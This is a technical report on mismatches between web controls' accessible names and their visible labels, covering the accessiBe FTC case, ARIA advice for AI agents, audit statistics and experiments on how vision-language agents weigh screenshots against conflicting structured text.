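The complaint does not show who wrote each wrong name. The FTC describes "websites running the accessWidget software", so some of the errors may have been in the original pages, and accessWidget failed to repair them. The "Brown bread" description reads like the output of image-recognition software, but the site's developer could have given the button the name "previous", perhaps by reusing a component from a picture carousel. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors, including inaccurate labels and roles, on nearly all the sites they examined.

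The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on these allegations. The Commission voted 3–0 for the final order, which, according to the FTC's *accessiBe Inc*, became final in April 2025. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million, as the FTC describes it, and bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any site WCAG-compliant or keep it so. It does not prohibit the overlay from writing labels.

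In *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, accessiBe stresses that it settled without admitting anything. It attributes most of the claims to outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and says that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. The errors could still have been real, since both the websites and the overlay may have changed. The FTC describes the errors without naming the sites, so they are hard for anyone else to check.

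The case is better evidence that such errors occur on sites with overlays than that overlays cause them. To find out whether an overlay wrote a particular name, someone would have to load the page with and without the overlay's script and compare the two accessibility trees.

### OpenAI's advice to add ARIA for Atlas

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, including an agent that could operate pages for the user. In the launch announcement, OpenAI told site owners that they could add "ARIA tags" to make the agent work better on their sites. The help page *Publishers and Developers* said that Atlas interpreted pages using "the same labels and roles that support screen readers". It advised developers to follow ARIA best practices by adding descriptive roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms.

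Within days, accessibility specialists objected to the advice on OpenAI's help page. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, argued that OpenAI had misunderstood what ARIA is for. In his view, developers should use HTML's own buttons, links and labels, and turn to ARIA only where HTML has no suitable element. Steve Faulkner made a similar point in HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first*, whose title suggests that ChatGPT itself gave better advice than the help page.

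Roselli's larger worry was search engine optimization (SEO), the business of making pages rank higher in search results. Marketers have long filled the `alt` text of images with keywords, and Roselli had already seen the same in `aria-label`. He expected OpenAI's advice to encourage more of it, on the theory that an agent would favor a page with the right words in its labels. A shop might write this:

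```html
<button aria-label="Buy cheap running shoes with free delivery">Buy</button>
```

```
screen:  Buy
tree:    button "Buy cheap running shoes with free delivery"
```

A screen reader user would have to listen to the advertisement for free delivery at every button. The name would pass the containment test because it contains "Buy". If the shop later dropped free delivery and corrected only the visible page, an agent could still report the old offer to its user.

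Roselli objects partly because he regards OpenAI's use of web content as theft, which is a separate issue from whether labels are accurate. He suggests that site owners avoid unnecessary ARIA partly to hinder that use. His argument about keyword stuffing doesn't depend on this view.

A commenter on Roselli's post gave a reason for OpenAI's advice. Many sites build buttons from `div` elements, plain boxes with a script attached. ARIA can make such a box recognizable as a button without a rewrite of the page, which should help an agent put items in a shopping cart. Roselli agreed that this was probably why OpenAI had pointed developers to ARIA. The three versions compare as follows:

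| Markup | In the accessibility tree |
|---|---|
| `<div onclick="add()">Add to cart</div>` | text "Add to cart" |
| `<div onclick="add()" role="button" tabindex="0">Add to cart</div>` | button "Add to cart" |
| `<button onclick="add()">Add to cart</button>` | button "Add to cart" |

The HTML button is simpler and safer because the ARIA version needs another script before it works from the keyboard. Neither version needs an `aria-label`, since both take their names from the visible text and the name changes whenever that text does. OpenAI's advice grouped roles with labels, but only labels add a second piece of text that can stop matching the visible one.

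Marketers passed the advice on. Kick Point, a marketing agency, conceded that Atlas barely worked but recommended adding ARIA anyway, to prepare for later AI tools and to gain "immediate compliance and SEO benefits". But *What AI Agents See* (2026), an article from the SEO software company Sitebulb, compares stuffing ARIA labels to keyword stuffing and says that extra labels on ordinary buttons confuse screen readers without helping agents. One of its experts recalled that a ChatGPT executive suggested labeling buttons for agents and an accessibility specialist strongly objected. Sitebulb doesn't name either person or date the exchange.

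OpenAI has since withdrawn the Atlas browser, which lasted nine months according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Browsers Are Backward Because Agents Never Needed The Visual Layer*. The address that once held the ARIA advice now leads to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which covers saved data and how to uninstall the browser. The advice disappeared along with the product, so its removal is not evidence that OpenAI accepted the criticism.

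### Lighthouse's checks for agents

By then Google had released Lighthouse 13.3.0 (May 7, 2026), which gave site owners a new category of checks called Agentic Browsing. Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* states that agents "rely on the accessibility tree as their primary data model." The checks cover the tree, layout stability, a summary file for AI systems, and WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a site offer its functions directly to agents.

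The accessibility check reuses some of axe-core's tests. In *What Lighthouse's Agentic Browsing Audit Actually Checks*, Terekhov counted 38 rules in the source code. A single violation anywhere on the page fails the whole check. When Terekhov tested well-known sites in August 2026, Shopify failed because of invalid ARIA roles and buttons without names, while Stripe passed.

Google's announcement of the tools also failed the audit. Nishimura ran it on that page in *I'll run the Agentic Browsing category in Lighthouse via chrome-devtools-mcp* and found headings with `role="presentation"`. Lighthouse reported a conflict, meaning the markup also gave browsers a reason to ignore the role. Some or all of the headings may therefore have remained headings in the accessibility tree.

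Google describes its name check as making sure that every interactive element has a name. That catches the picture-only button and the form field with no label. None of the rules Terekhov mentions by name compares a control's name with its visible text, so a site owner could clear a failure by adding any label, even a wrong one. The table applies a check for the presence of a name and W3C's containment test to the examples above.

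| Visible label | Accessible name | Has a name | Passes containment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to wishlist | Add to cart | yes | no |
| Unmute | Mute | yes | no |
| Delete project | Archive project | yes | no |
| Löschen | Delete | yes | no |
| Choose (Premium plan) | Choose Basic | yes | yes |
| Buy | Buy cheap running shoes with free delivery | yes | yes |

Lighthouse includes axe-core's test for name mismatches, but version 13.3.0 gave it no weight in the ordinary accessibility score and did not display the result. Google explains in the program's configuration file that experimental rules always have a weight of 0. A non-experimental WCAG rule with the same "serious" impact has a weight of 7. Axe-core began running the rule by default in version 4.14.0, as Fiers reported. If a later version of Lighthouse counted the rule, it would flag four of the six names in the table.

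Google presents its agent checks cautiously. *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) says "Accessibility is for humans first" and calls the new category "informational and unbenchmarked". The category shows how many checks a page passes and does not rank sites. Companies may still sell services around it. For instance, accessiBe has published a guide to the audit that also promotes its monitoring product.

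### Labels for agents and labels for people

Google and Roselli disagree more about what site owners will do once they learn that agents read their markup than about what good markup is. Google's *Accessibility for agents* argues that a missing label can stop both an agent and a person with a visual disability from completing a task, so adding the label helps both. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, has argued that agents resemble assistive technologies in many ways and benefit from the same features. Commercial interest in agents could also fund repairs that disabled users have requested for years.

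Roselli rejects Willison's comparison. In June 2026 he added Google's statement about the accessibility tree to his post and predicted that misuse of ARIA would keep rising. He compared AI companies to delivery robots that clog sidewalks and get in the way of wheelchair users.

Google's argument is strongest for controls with no name, such as an unnamed picture-only button, which is useless to a screen reader user and difficult for many agents. A correct label helps both. Roselli's argument is strongest for controls that already have visible text, because an `aria-label` adds little there and can go wrong in the ways described above. He bases his prediction about keyword stuffing on the history of `alt` text and on examples he has seen. Neither he nor Google has measured whether advice about agents has made names better or worse.

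Google's wording fits this distinction better than OpenAI's did. Google recommends "semantic HTML and proper ARIA labeling", in that order, while OpenAI's help page mentioned only ARIA. A developer who follows Google's order would use a real `button` element, let its visible text supply the name, and save `aria-label` for controls without text.

When a name needs context, the developer can usually take it from text that is already on the page. The price list above needs only a different identifier for each plan:

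```html
<h3 id="plan-2">Premium</h3>
<button id="choose-2" aria-labelledby="choose-2 plan-2">Choose</button>
```

The name is now "Choose Premium". If the shop renames the plan "Plus", the heading and the button's name change together, and so does the line in the agent's next snapshot.

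## How often names and visible text differ

No web-wide rate of name mismatches is known. The largest automated surveys of web pages don't count them, so the best direct evidence comes from small, in-depth audits. In Austria, 8 of the 23 public websites that auditors checked in 2024 failed the label-in-name criterion.

Much larger counts exist, but they mostly measure other faults. Many count missing names, where an agent reads only `button`. Others count ghost entries, which are items in the accessibility tree that have no match on the screen, so an agent may read `button "Log in"` where a person sees no button. Neither kind measures the share of names that are wrong, where an agent reads "Log in" and a person sees "Delete account".

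### Austrian audits of public websites

FFG, Austria's research promotion agency, monitors the accessibility of the country's public-sector websites. FFG's *In-depth checks websites* gives results for 49 WCAG criteria, including Label in Name. Many of the 49 need a person's judgment, such as whether keyboard focus moves through a page in a sensible order. FFG publishes only percentages, but with 23 sites a year it is easy to work out the number of sites:

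| Year | Pages checked | Sites that failed Label in Name | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 460 | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| 2023 | about 400 | 5 of 23 | 22% |
| 2024 | about 390 | 8 of 23 | 35% |

FFG's *Development 2022 to 2024* lists the criterion among those that improved, because the failure rate was 26 percentage points lower in 2024 than in 2022. But the failure rate rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2024. With 23 sites, each site changes the rate by more than 4 points. Even if the 2024 sites were a random sample, 8 failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 55%. Over the three years, 27 of 69 checks (39%) found a failure.

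The results for mobile apps vary even more from year to year. FFG reports that 53% of apps failed the criterion in 2022, 7% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. These percentages are consistent with samples of 17 apps in 2022 and 15 in both 2023 and 2024, so the 7% was probably one app.

These are shares of sites and apps, but a reviewer who wants to know how likely one logged name is to be wrong needs a share of controls. The two shares can differ greatly, because one bad name is enough to make a site fail. Suppose the auditors looked at 17 pages on each site in 2024 and each page had 50 controls, for a total of 19,550 controls. If the 8 failing sites had one mismatch each, 0.04% of the controls would have a mismatch. If every control on those 8 sites had a mismatch, the share would be 35%. The true share is presumably much nearer the low end, but FFG's figures don't show where it falls.

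The Austrian failures may also include missing names, which can fail both Label in Name and the broader criterion on names, roles and values. All 23 sites failed the broader criterion in 2022 and 2024, and all but one did in 2023, but only a minority failed Label in Name in the last two years.

### What the British audits can bound

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) checks public-sector websites too, but it publishes a list of the most common problems instead of a result for every criterion. Its report *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers January 2022 to September 2024. GDS auditors tested 52 websites in detail, using automated tools, manual checks and assistive technology, and found 2,736 issues.

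Label in Name is not among the ten most common criteria on that list. The tenth accounts for 3.2% of the issues, so Label in Name accounts for at most that share, which is fewer than 90 issues, or fewer than two per site on average. The auditors counted repeated failures of one kind on the same page as a single issue, so a page with ten mismatched buttons would add only one to the total.

It would be a mistake to conclude that at most 3.2% of the sites had a mismatch. A fault that turns up on one or two pages of many different sites makes up a small share of issues and a large share of sites. Government Digital Service also ran simpler tests on 1,151 websites and published both shares for these:

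| Criterion | Share of all issues | Share of websites |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast (Minimum) | 13.0% | 77.3% |
| Non-text Content (text alternatives for images) | 3.0% | 36.8% |
| Page Titled | outside the top ten, so at most 3.0% | 51.9% |

More than half of the websites had a problem with page titles, although page titles did not make the top ten by number of issues. Label in Name problems could be similarly widespread. Fewer than 90 issues could include one on each of the 52 sites, or they could all come from a handful of sites. The British result is therefore compatible with Austria's 35% and with a much lower rate, but it rules out auditors having found mismatches on many pages of most sites.

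The simpler tests covered a larger sample but provide little evidence about mismatches, because they relied on axe, whose mismatch rule was off by default in those years, and on manual checks for things like keyboard access and zoom. The Government Digital Service also tested 21 mobile apps in detail and found 880 issues. Label in Name was outside the ten most common there as well, so it accounted for about 21 issues or fewer.

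### Why the largest surveys have no figure

HTTP Archive crawls 17 million websites each month and runs Google's Lighthouse on their pages, so its data might show how often names and visible text differ. Its running report, *Accessibility*, charts the share of pages that pass particular Lighthouse checks, including whether buttons, links and form fields have names.

Lighthouse also includes axe-core's mismatch test, but as of version 13.3.0 it hid the result. If HTTP Archive's data include that result, someone could calculate a mismatch rate from them, though it would miss the same mismatches as the containment test.

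The other large survey is the WebAIM Million, a yearly scan of the home pages of the top million websites. WebAIM (2025) used its own tool, WAVE, and found that 96% of the errors it detected were of six types: low-contrast text, missing alternative text, missing form labels, empty links, empty buttons and missing document language. None of the six is a mismatch between a control's accessible name and its visible label.

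Researchers have also collected real mismatches for experiments, including 225 from 38 live websites. These collections can't show how common they are, because the researchers searched specifically for mismatches.

### How many buttons could have a mismatch

The surveys do show how often developers set names separately from visible text. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of the yearly Web Almanac, found `aria-label` on 70% of desktop pages and 68% of mobile pages, although another passage gives a figure of nearly 66%. About 30% of desktop pages used `aria-labelledby`.

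For buttons, the chapter also identifies where the name comes from. On desktop pages, 28% of buttons took their names from `aria-label`, 5% from a `value` attribute and 1% from a `title`. About 9% had no name. Most of the others presumably took their names from their own text, so a mismatch is unlikely for them.

The 28% is a ceiling for one cause of mismatches, an `aria-label` on the button itself. It includes every magnifying glass with the name "Search" and every "×" with the name "Close". These buttons show no words, so Label in Name does not apply. To get from 28% to a mismatch rate, one would need two more numbers:

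```
mismatched buttons = 28% of buttons
                     × share of these that also show text
                     × share of those whose name differs from the text
```

Nobody seems to have published how many buttons with an `aria-label` also show text, or how many of those have a mismatch. If the fractions were a third and a fifth, about 2% of all buttons would have a mismatch. Those two fractions are made up, and other plausible guesses would give a result several times higher or lower.

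HTTP Archive reports an increase of 4% to 5% in buttons that have no visible label and get their names from `aria-label` alone. It calls this a "concerning trend" because the words a screen reader announces don't appear on the screen. The concern is fair for voice control, since users have to guess what to call an icon. But these buttons can't have a name mismatch, even if their names are wrong, because they have no visible text for the name to differ from.

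According to the same chapter, about 2% of desktop sites use an accessibility overlay, and only 0.2% of the 1,000 most visited sites do. So even if overlays often write wrong names, they can't account for many of the wrong names on the web as a whole.

### ARIA use and detected errors

ARIA use is growing quickly, which creates more places where a name can be wrong. WebAIM counted nearly 106 ARIA attributes per home page in 2025, almost five times as many as in 2019. On average, 25 of these supplied a name or description, 28% more than a year earlier. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Cutmore, 2026) reports more than 133 ARIA attributes per page for 2026.

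Pages with ARIA also have more errors. In the 2025 scan, home pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors and those without averaged 27. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), an article from a web development company, gives the 2026 averages as 59.1 and 42. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average across all home pages rose from 51 errors to 56.1.

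WebAIM cautions against reading this as evidence that ARIA makes pages worse, because pages with ARIA tend to be more complex and so have more places for errors of every kind. Its data support that caution. Low-contrast text made up 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page in 2025, and an ARIA attribute doesn't change the color of text. The gap between pages with and without ARIA also shrank from 30 errors to about 17 in a year when ARIA use went up, which is hard to explain if ARIA caused most of the gap.

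The comparison is even weaker for name mismatches, because none of the scan's main error types is a mismatch. The scan would count an unlabeled icon as an error but could report no errors on a page where every button has a wrong `aria-label`. The count of ARIA attributes is more useful here, and like the 28% of buttons, it measures the opportunity for mismatches.

### Accessibility text in a different language from the page

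*Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (Bhuiyan, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) counted mismatches like that of the German button that shows "Löschen" but has the name "Delete". It covered 120,000 popular websites, 10,000 for each of 12 languages that mostly use non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi, Bangla, Thai and Japanese. The researchers kept a site only if at least half of its visible text was in the language being studied. They loaded each site through a server in the country concerned to get the pages that local visitors would see.

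They then compared the language of the visible text with that of the accessibility text (`alt` text, ARIA labels, form labels and similar attributes). In India and Bangladesh, more than 40% of the sites had less than 10% of their accessibility text in the local language. The same was true of more than a quarter of the sites in Thailand, China and Hong Kong, but of fewer than 10% in Japan and Israel. On a Bangladeshi government portal for teachers, more than 98% of the visible text was in Bangla, but only one of the 79 images with `alt` text had it in Bangla.

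Most of this probably concerns images rather than controls. The researchers found that, on average, 62% of a site's buttons and 96% of its links had no developer-supplied text in their attributes. Those controls usually take their names from their visible text, so the two are in the same language. Images were much more likely to have an attribute. English `alt` text for a photograph on a Hindi page is a problem for a blind reader, but the photograph has no visible label for it to contradict.

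Bhuiyan and colleagues found that 79% of the informative accessibility text in Bangladesh was in English. To decide what was informative, they first discarded file names, placeholders, most single words and common actions such as "search" and "close". That makes sense for image descriptions, but it also discards many good button names, so the 79% can't serve as an estimate for buttons.

The study has stronger evidence on why such mismatches survive. The researchers built test pages for 12 types of element, such as buttons, links and form fields, and gave each one text in the wrong language. All 12 passed Lighthouse's checks. The researchers then wrote an extension that checks whether an image's `alt` text is in the language of the page, and tested it on 10,000 sites from Bangladesh and Thailand. With this check added, the share of sites with a Lighthouse accessibility score above 90 fell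 from 43% to 15.8%.

### Missing names on web pages

Surveys count missing names far more thoroughly than wrong ones, because software can detect an empty name without having to interpret anything. The results still vary a good deal with the sample and the denominator:

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | buttons on desktop pages with no name | about 9% |
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | form inputs on desktop pages with no name | about 25% |
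| WebAIM, 2025 | form inputs on home pages without a proper label | 34.2% |
| WebAIM, 2025 | home pages with at least one empty button | 29.6% |
| WebAIM, 2025 | home pages with at least one missing form label | 48.2% |

The two figures for form inputs differ partly because of placeholders. In the HTTP Archive data, another 24% of desktop inputs had only a placeholder as their name. These inputs have a name in the accessibility tree, but WebAIM does not accept a placeholder as a proper label. The samples also differ, since HTTP Archive covers many more sites and includes pages other than the home page.

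The Government Digital Service describes a typical way for form fields to end up without names. A date of birth has separate boxes for day, month and year, with one visible label for all three, and the developer connects that label to only one box. A person can see what the other two boxes are for, but an agent gets them as text boxes without names.

### Missing descriptions in Android apps

In Android apps, a developer can give an icon or other element a content description, a short text that the phone's screen reader announces when the element shows no words. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted these descriptions in Rico and AndroidControl, two collections of app screens that researchers use to train and test AI agents. Rico, from 2017, has 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, consists of recordings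 of people carrying out tasks, and the study used 49,822 of its screens.

Under the study's rule, an element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something a person can tap or fill in. Layout containers and embedded web pages don't count. Coverage is the share of these elements that have a description:

```
coverage        = elements that need a description and have one
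                  / elements that need a description

Rico:             89,146 /   502,585 = 17.74%
AndroidControl:  837,536 / 1,462,544 = 57.27%
```

Text fields, checkboxes and other input controls had the lowest description coverage, at 2.20% in Rico and 27.21% in AndroidControl. Tappable graphics without text, which most need a description, had coverage of 33.20% in Rico and 62.75% in AndroidControl.

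The 40-point difference between the collections doesn't measure how much apps improved in seven years, because the apps, capture methods and Android versions also differed. AndroidControl uses apps chosen to suit its tasks, and those were probably better maintained than the wide range of apps in Rico. Both figures also somewhat overstate the problem, since some of the images are decorative and need no description, and a screen reader can sometimes find a name elsewhere, such as in a field's hint text. Counting hints raises the coverage of input controls in AndroidControl from 27.21% to 30.99%.

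These percentages don't measure name mismatches such as "Log in" versus "Sign in". The study's rule doesn't require a description for an element that shows text, so the calculation leaves out the elements whose names could contradict their visible labels.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for one type of bad description, the placeholder. They counted a description as uninformative if it only named the type of element, like "image" or "button", repeated the element's internal identifier, or was a single character or a bare number. By this rule, 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% of those in AndroidControl were uninformative. They point out that their keyword rule would miss a description that is fluent but wrong. For example, it would not flag "Delete" on an archive icon.

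The researchers also matched 26,205 taps in AndroidControl to the elements under them, and these tapped elements are closer to what an action record contains. Among tappable graphics without text, about 70% of those that people tapped had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. Most of the difference arose because the tasks led people to screens with better descriptions, and about 3.5 points came from which element they tapped on a given screen.

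A log that identified each target by its content description would therefore have had no name for about 30% of the tapped icons. The taps come from human demonstrations, and an agent might tap different icons. Even so, the share of missing names in a log can differ from the share on the screens it covers, and the same is presumably true of wrong names.

### Entries with nothing on the screen

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 48.7% of the items in Rico's raw screen layouts had zero or negative area, so they could not have appeared on the screen. Android normally marks such items as not visible, so software can skip them. Of about 6.4 million items in total, only 1,716 had no area and were still marked as visible.

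Area is a crude test, since an item can have a normal recorded size and still show nothing. *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, 2022) describes CLAY, a Google Research system that compares each item with the screenshot. The researchers trained models on human annotations of 59,555 Rico screens to find ghosts, the items with no valid visual representation. The models reached an F1 score of 82.7%, which combines the share of flagged items that were ghosts with the share of ghosts that the models flagged. This score measures how well the models detect ghosts, so it isn't evidence of how common ghosts are.

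Both counts come from raw layouts of 2017 apps. An agent that reads a filtered accessibility tree on a current phone should encounter fewer elements that aren't visible on screen, though neither study measured how many fewer.

A web page may hide a control on purpose. A "skip link", for example, lets keyboard users jump past a site's menu to the main content, and it often stays hidden until the user tabs to it. HTTP Archive found skip links on about 24% of pages. If a log contains `click link "Skip to main content"` and the screenshot shows no such link, the page may well be working as its developer intended.

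## An experiment with conflicting text from 38 live websites

Some AI agents receive a page in two forms, a screenshot and a structured text copy made from the HTML or the accessibility tree. If the two disagree, the agent's next step depends on which one the model follows. An experiment published in July 2026 tested which one seven AI models follow, partly using conflicts found on 38 live websites.

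In the test with the live websites, four of the models almost never answered with an `aria-label` that differed from the visible text when asked what text an element showed. With stale snapshots, in which the structured text held an older value of the same field, they gave the older value on 38% to 88% of the items. In separate tests where models had to click, wrong text in the list of elements usually led them to click the wrong element.

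An agent needs both a screenshot and the structured text of a page to notice a conflict between them, and most agents have only one. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source agents, of which 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structured text alone, and 27% on both. They confirmed 335 failures in these programs and traced 26.3% of them to observations that were missing, wrong, outdated or incomplete. Because they started from bug reports, that figure is a share of known failures, not the rate at which agents fail.

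### How the test separates the picture from the text

The experiment has 735 test items. Each consists of a screenshot, a structured text and a question with two possible answers. In one item, an element in the screenshot reads "Reservations". The researchers left the screenshot unchanged but changed the element's structured text to "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the same page. The model had to choose between "Reservations" and "Budget Truck".

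The same items also came in versions where the picture and the text agreed, and in versions where the model received only one of them or neither. The researchers also changed the picture while leaving the text correct. Because only one source changed at a time, they could tell which one had changed the model's answer. Software scored the answers by exact match.

| Items | Number | Where the conflict came from |
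|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | the researchers changed the structured text |
| Icons and similar controls in Android apps | 50 | the researchers changed the structured text |
| Icons and text labels in desktop programs | 60 | the researchers changed the structured text |
| Android elements that might not be on the screen | 250 | it was already in the data |
| Android elements that are on the screen | 30 | no conflict, for comparison |
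| Text on live websites | 225 | it was already on the page |

Three of the seven models came from OpenAI: GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano and the older GPT-4o. The other four were open models that the researchers ran themselves, with 7 billion to 30 billion parameters. One of these, OS-Atlas-7B, had special training in operating interfaces.

### The structure-following rate and the Perception-Fusion Gap

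The structure-following rate is the share of items on which a model gives the answer in the structured text when the screenshot shows a different one. A model might do this because it cannot read the screenshot, so the researchers also calculated a Perception-Fusion Gap. This is the share of items on which the model switches to the answer in the structured text when given both sources, counting only items it gets right from the screenshot alone.

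GPT-5.4's published rates for the 120 web items correspond to these counts:

```
items                                           120
right from the screenshot alone                 111
followed the structured text under conflict      66
  of which right from the screenshot alone       57

structure-following rate  =  66 / 120  =  55%
Perception-Fusion Gap     =  57 / 111  =  51%
```

So GPT-5.4 could read nearly all the screenshots, but wrong text beside the picture changed its answer on about half of those it could read. The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees:

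| Model | Structure-following rate, web items | Perception-Fusion Gap, web items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41% | 30% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 51% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 77% | 73% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79% | 76% |

Two human experts saw the same screenshots and structured text for 120 of the items, and each made the mistake of following the structured text on only 3% of them. Most of their other errors were on small, blurry web images, where they said they could not tell. The researchers had created the conflicts in all 120 items, so there is no human result for the live websites.

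Two further checks suggest that the open models read the text on the screen but answered against it. When the researchers cropped the web images to the text in question, the models read 91% to 93% of them correctly. The researchers also blanked the wrong value inside the input of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This switched its answer to the on-screen text in 63% of the web cases where it had followed the structured text, compared with 3% when they blanked the same amount of other text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures that contradict what a model expects from its training. The model registers the visual detail but may still give the expected answer.

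The effect was weaker for icons. Five of the seven models went by the picture on 80% to 98% of the Android icon items, even though the structured text gave a wrong label. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B.

Relying on structured text can also be the right choice. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot, two models answered correctly 54% and 59% of the time, little better than chance. Adding correct structured text raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%.

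### The conflicts found on live websites

To find conflicts that nobody had planted, the researchers sent an automated browser to 38 websites. It saved each page's HTML and a screenshot, and looked for visible elements where the two differed in one of three ways:

| Type of conflict | What differed from the text on the screen | Found | Kept after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aria-label` | the element's `aria-label` | 55 | 48 |
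| Title | the element's `title` | 105 | 92 |
| Stale snapshot | the element's own text, saved a little earlier | 65 | 42 |
| Total | | 225 | 182 |

For the `aria-label` and title items, the researchers kept an element only if neither text contained the other. This rule would keep a button that shows "Sign in" and has the name "Log in", but drop one that shows "Delete" and has the name "Delete draft only", although the second could mislead an agent more. The filter also catches fewer mismatches than W3C's containment test, because it drops elements whose name is only part of the visible label.

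The 55 `aria-label` items are the real-world examples closest to this report's subject. Most of the `title` items are probably not name mismatches, because their elements had visible text, which usually takes priority over a `title` as the accessible name.

Two annotators, which were AI models for the website items, then looked at each screenshot without the structured text and chose the value they saw. The researchers scored only the 182 items on which both confirmed the expected answer. This excluded more than a third of the stale items, largely because tickers and similar values are small on the screen.

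The 55 `aria-label` conflicts don't show how common such conflicts are on the web, because the appendix describes how the browser found them but not how many elements it examined. Fifty-five would be 1% of 5,500 elements with an `aria-label` and visible text, but 10% of 550. The researchers call natural conflicts frequent, but their data show only that such conflicts exist and that software can find them.

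The four open models took this part of the test. The table gives their structure-following rates:

| Model | `aria-label` | Title | Stale snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 3% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2% | 1% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% | 88% |

In the `aria-label` column, each percentage stands for one or two items out of 43 to 47.

### Why the low `aria-label` figure is only partly reassuring

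The question was about the text on the screen, not about which control to choose. For example, the button on the redesigned project page shows "Delete project" but has the name "Archive project". A model may correctly answer that the button shows "Delete project" and still click it to archive the project if its list of controls contains `button "Archive project"`. The experiment did not test clicks on controls with real `aria-label` conflicts.

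The form of the structured text may also have helped. In the HTML of the sign-in button, for example, `aria-label="Log in"` is right next to the visible text, "Sign in". If the models received both texts of an element, they could find the visible one in the structured text as well as in the screenshot. An agent that works from the accessibility tree may get only `button "Log in"`. The low figure therefore applies mainly to agents that read HTML along with a screenshot.

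### Why outdated values mislead models more often

The stale items were outdated copies of the page, not stale labels left by its author. To create them, the researchers saved the HTML, waited for a fixed time and then took the screenshot. On a page with a stock price, the result could look like this:

```
structured text, saved first:   101.32
screenshot, taken later:        101.35
```

The old price is the right kind of value in the right place, so it doesn't look wrong. An `aria-label` that differs completely from the visible text is easier to recognize as a description. The researchers explain it in much the same way, saying that their models resisted text that paraphrased what was on the screen and copied text that seemed to be an exact reading of it.

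A later experiment supports the idea that the strength of the evidence matters. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. They then replaced words in the passage or blurred the image, a little more each time. The models shifted gradually toward whichever source was still clear. A simple sum predicted their preferences fairly well:

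```
preference for the text's answer  =   a × evidence from the text
                                    + b × evidence from the image
                                    + preference before seeing either
```

Evidence for the text's answer counts as positive and evidence for the image's answer as negative. The weights a and b measure how much a model relies on each source. Suppose both weights are 1 and the model has no earlier preference. If the text contributes +3 and the image −5, the total is −2 and the model gives the image's answer. If the image is harder to read and contributes only −2, the total is +1 and the model gives the text's answer.

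In these terms, a stale price is strong evidence from the text, and small digits on the screen may be weak evidence from the image. That would explain the split between the `aria-label` and stale items, though nobody has fitted the formula to them. On scanned documents, where the answer often depends on small print, a mild blur switched one of Barua and colleagues' models from the image's answer to the text's.

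Which source a model follows can also change with the task. InternVL3-8B followed the stale text more than any other model in this experiment. But in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), where retrieved documents conflicted with images, InternVL3 consistently followed the image on 52.0% of the paired tests and the text on 15.2%.

### How snapshots become outdated in ordinary use

Scripts, timers and network responses can change a page between the agent's last look and its click, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains. Browsers offer agents no way to check the page and click in one indivisible step.

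Numbering the snapshots solves only part of the problem. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system that rejects an action if a newer snapshot has replaced the one the agent used. When a page changed but the system had not taken a new snapshot, the check had nothing newer to compare with, so the outdated action went through in both attempts.

In the July experiment, the screenshot was always the newer source, because the researchers took it last. In real use, screenshots also go out of date, so an agent that always prefers the screenshot would still need a recent one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested the effect of outdated screenshots on Qwen3.8-27B, which is newer than the open models in the July experiment. In one task, the agent had to type a login code from the screen, and the code changed two seconds after it appeared. The agent typed the old code in all 100 trials. When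 Chen and Wang's software replaced it with the current code just before typing, all 100 trials succeeded.

### What happened when the models had to click

The researchers tested clicks on 726 further items, from stock Android apps and from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and positions, and had to click the element with a given label. To create a conflict, the researchers swapped the text of the right element with that of another. For a dialog with two buttons, the result would look something like this:

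```
screen:  Save      (top)
         Cancel    (bottom)

list:    [1] "Cancel"   position of the top button
         [2] "Save"     position of the bottom button
```

An agent that has to click "Save" should choose 1, because "Save" appears there on the screen. Three open models chose the equivalent of 2 on 80% to 100% of the items, but made errors on at most 5% when there was no conflict. Errors stayed near zero when the researchers swapped the positions and left the text correct, so the text misled the models.

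Of the 36 misdirected Android taps that the researchers carried out and could verify, 25 opened a different page from the correct tap. On the web tasks, the models failed 85% to 100% of the time when the text conflicted.

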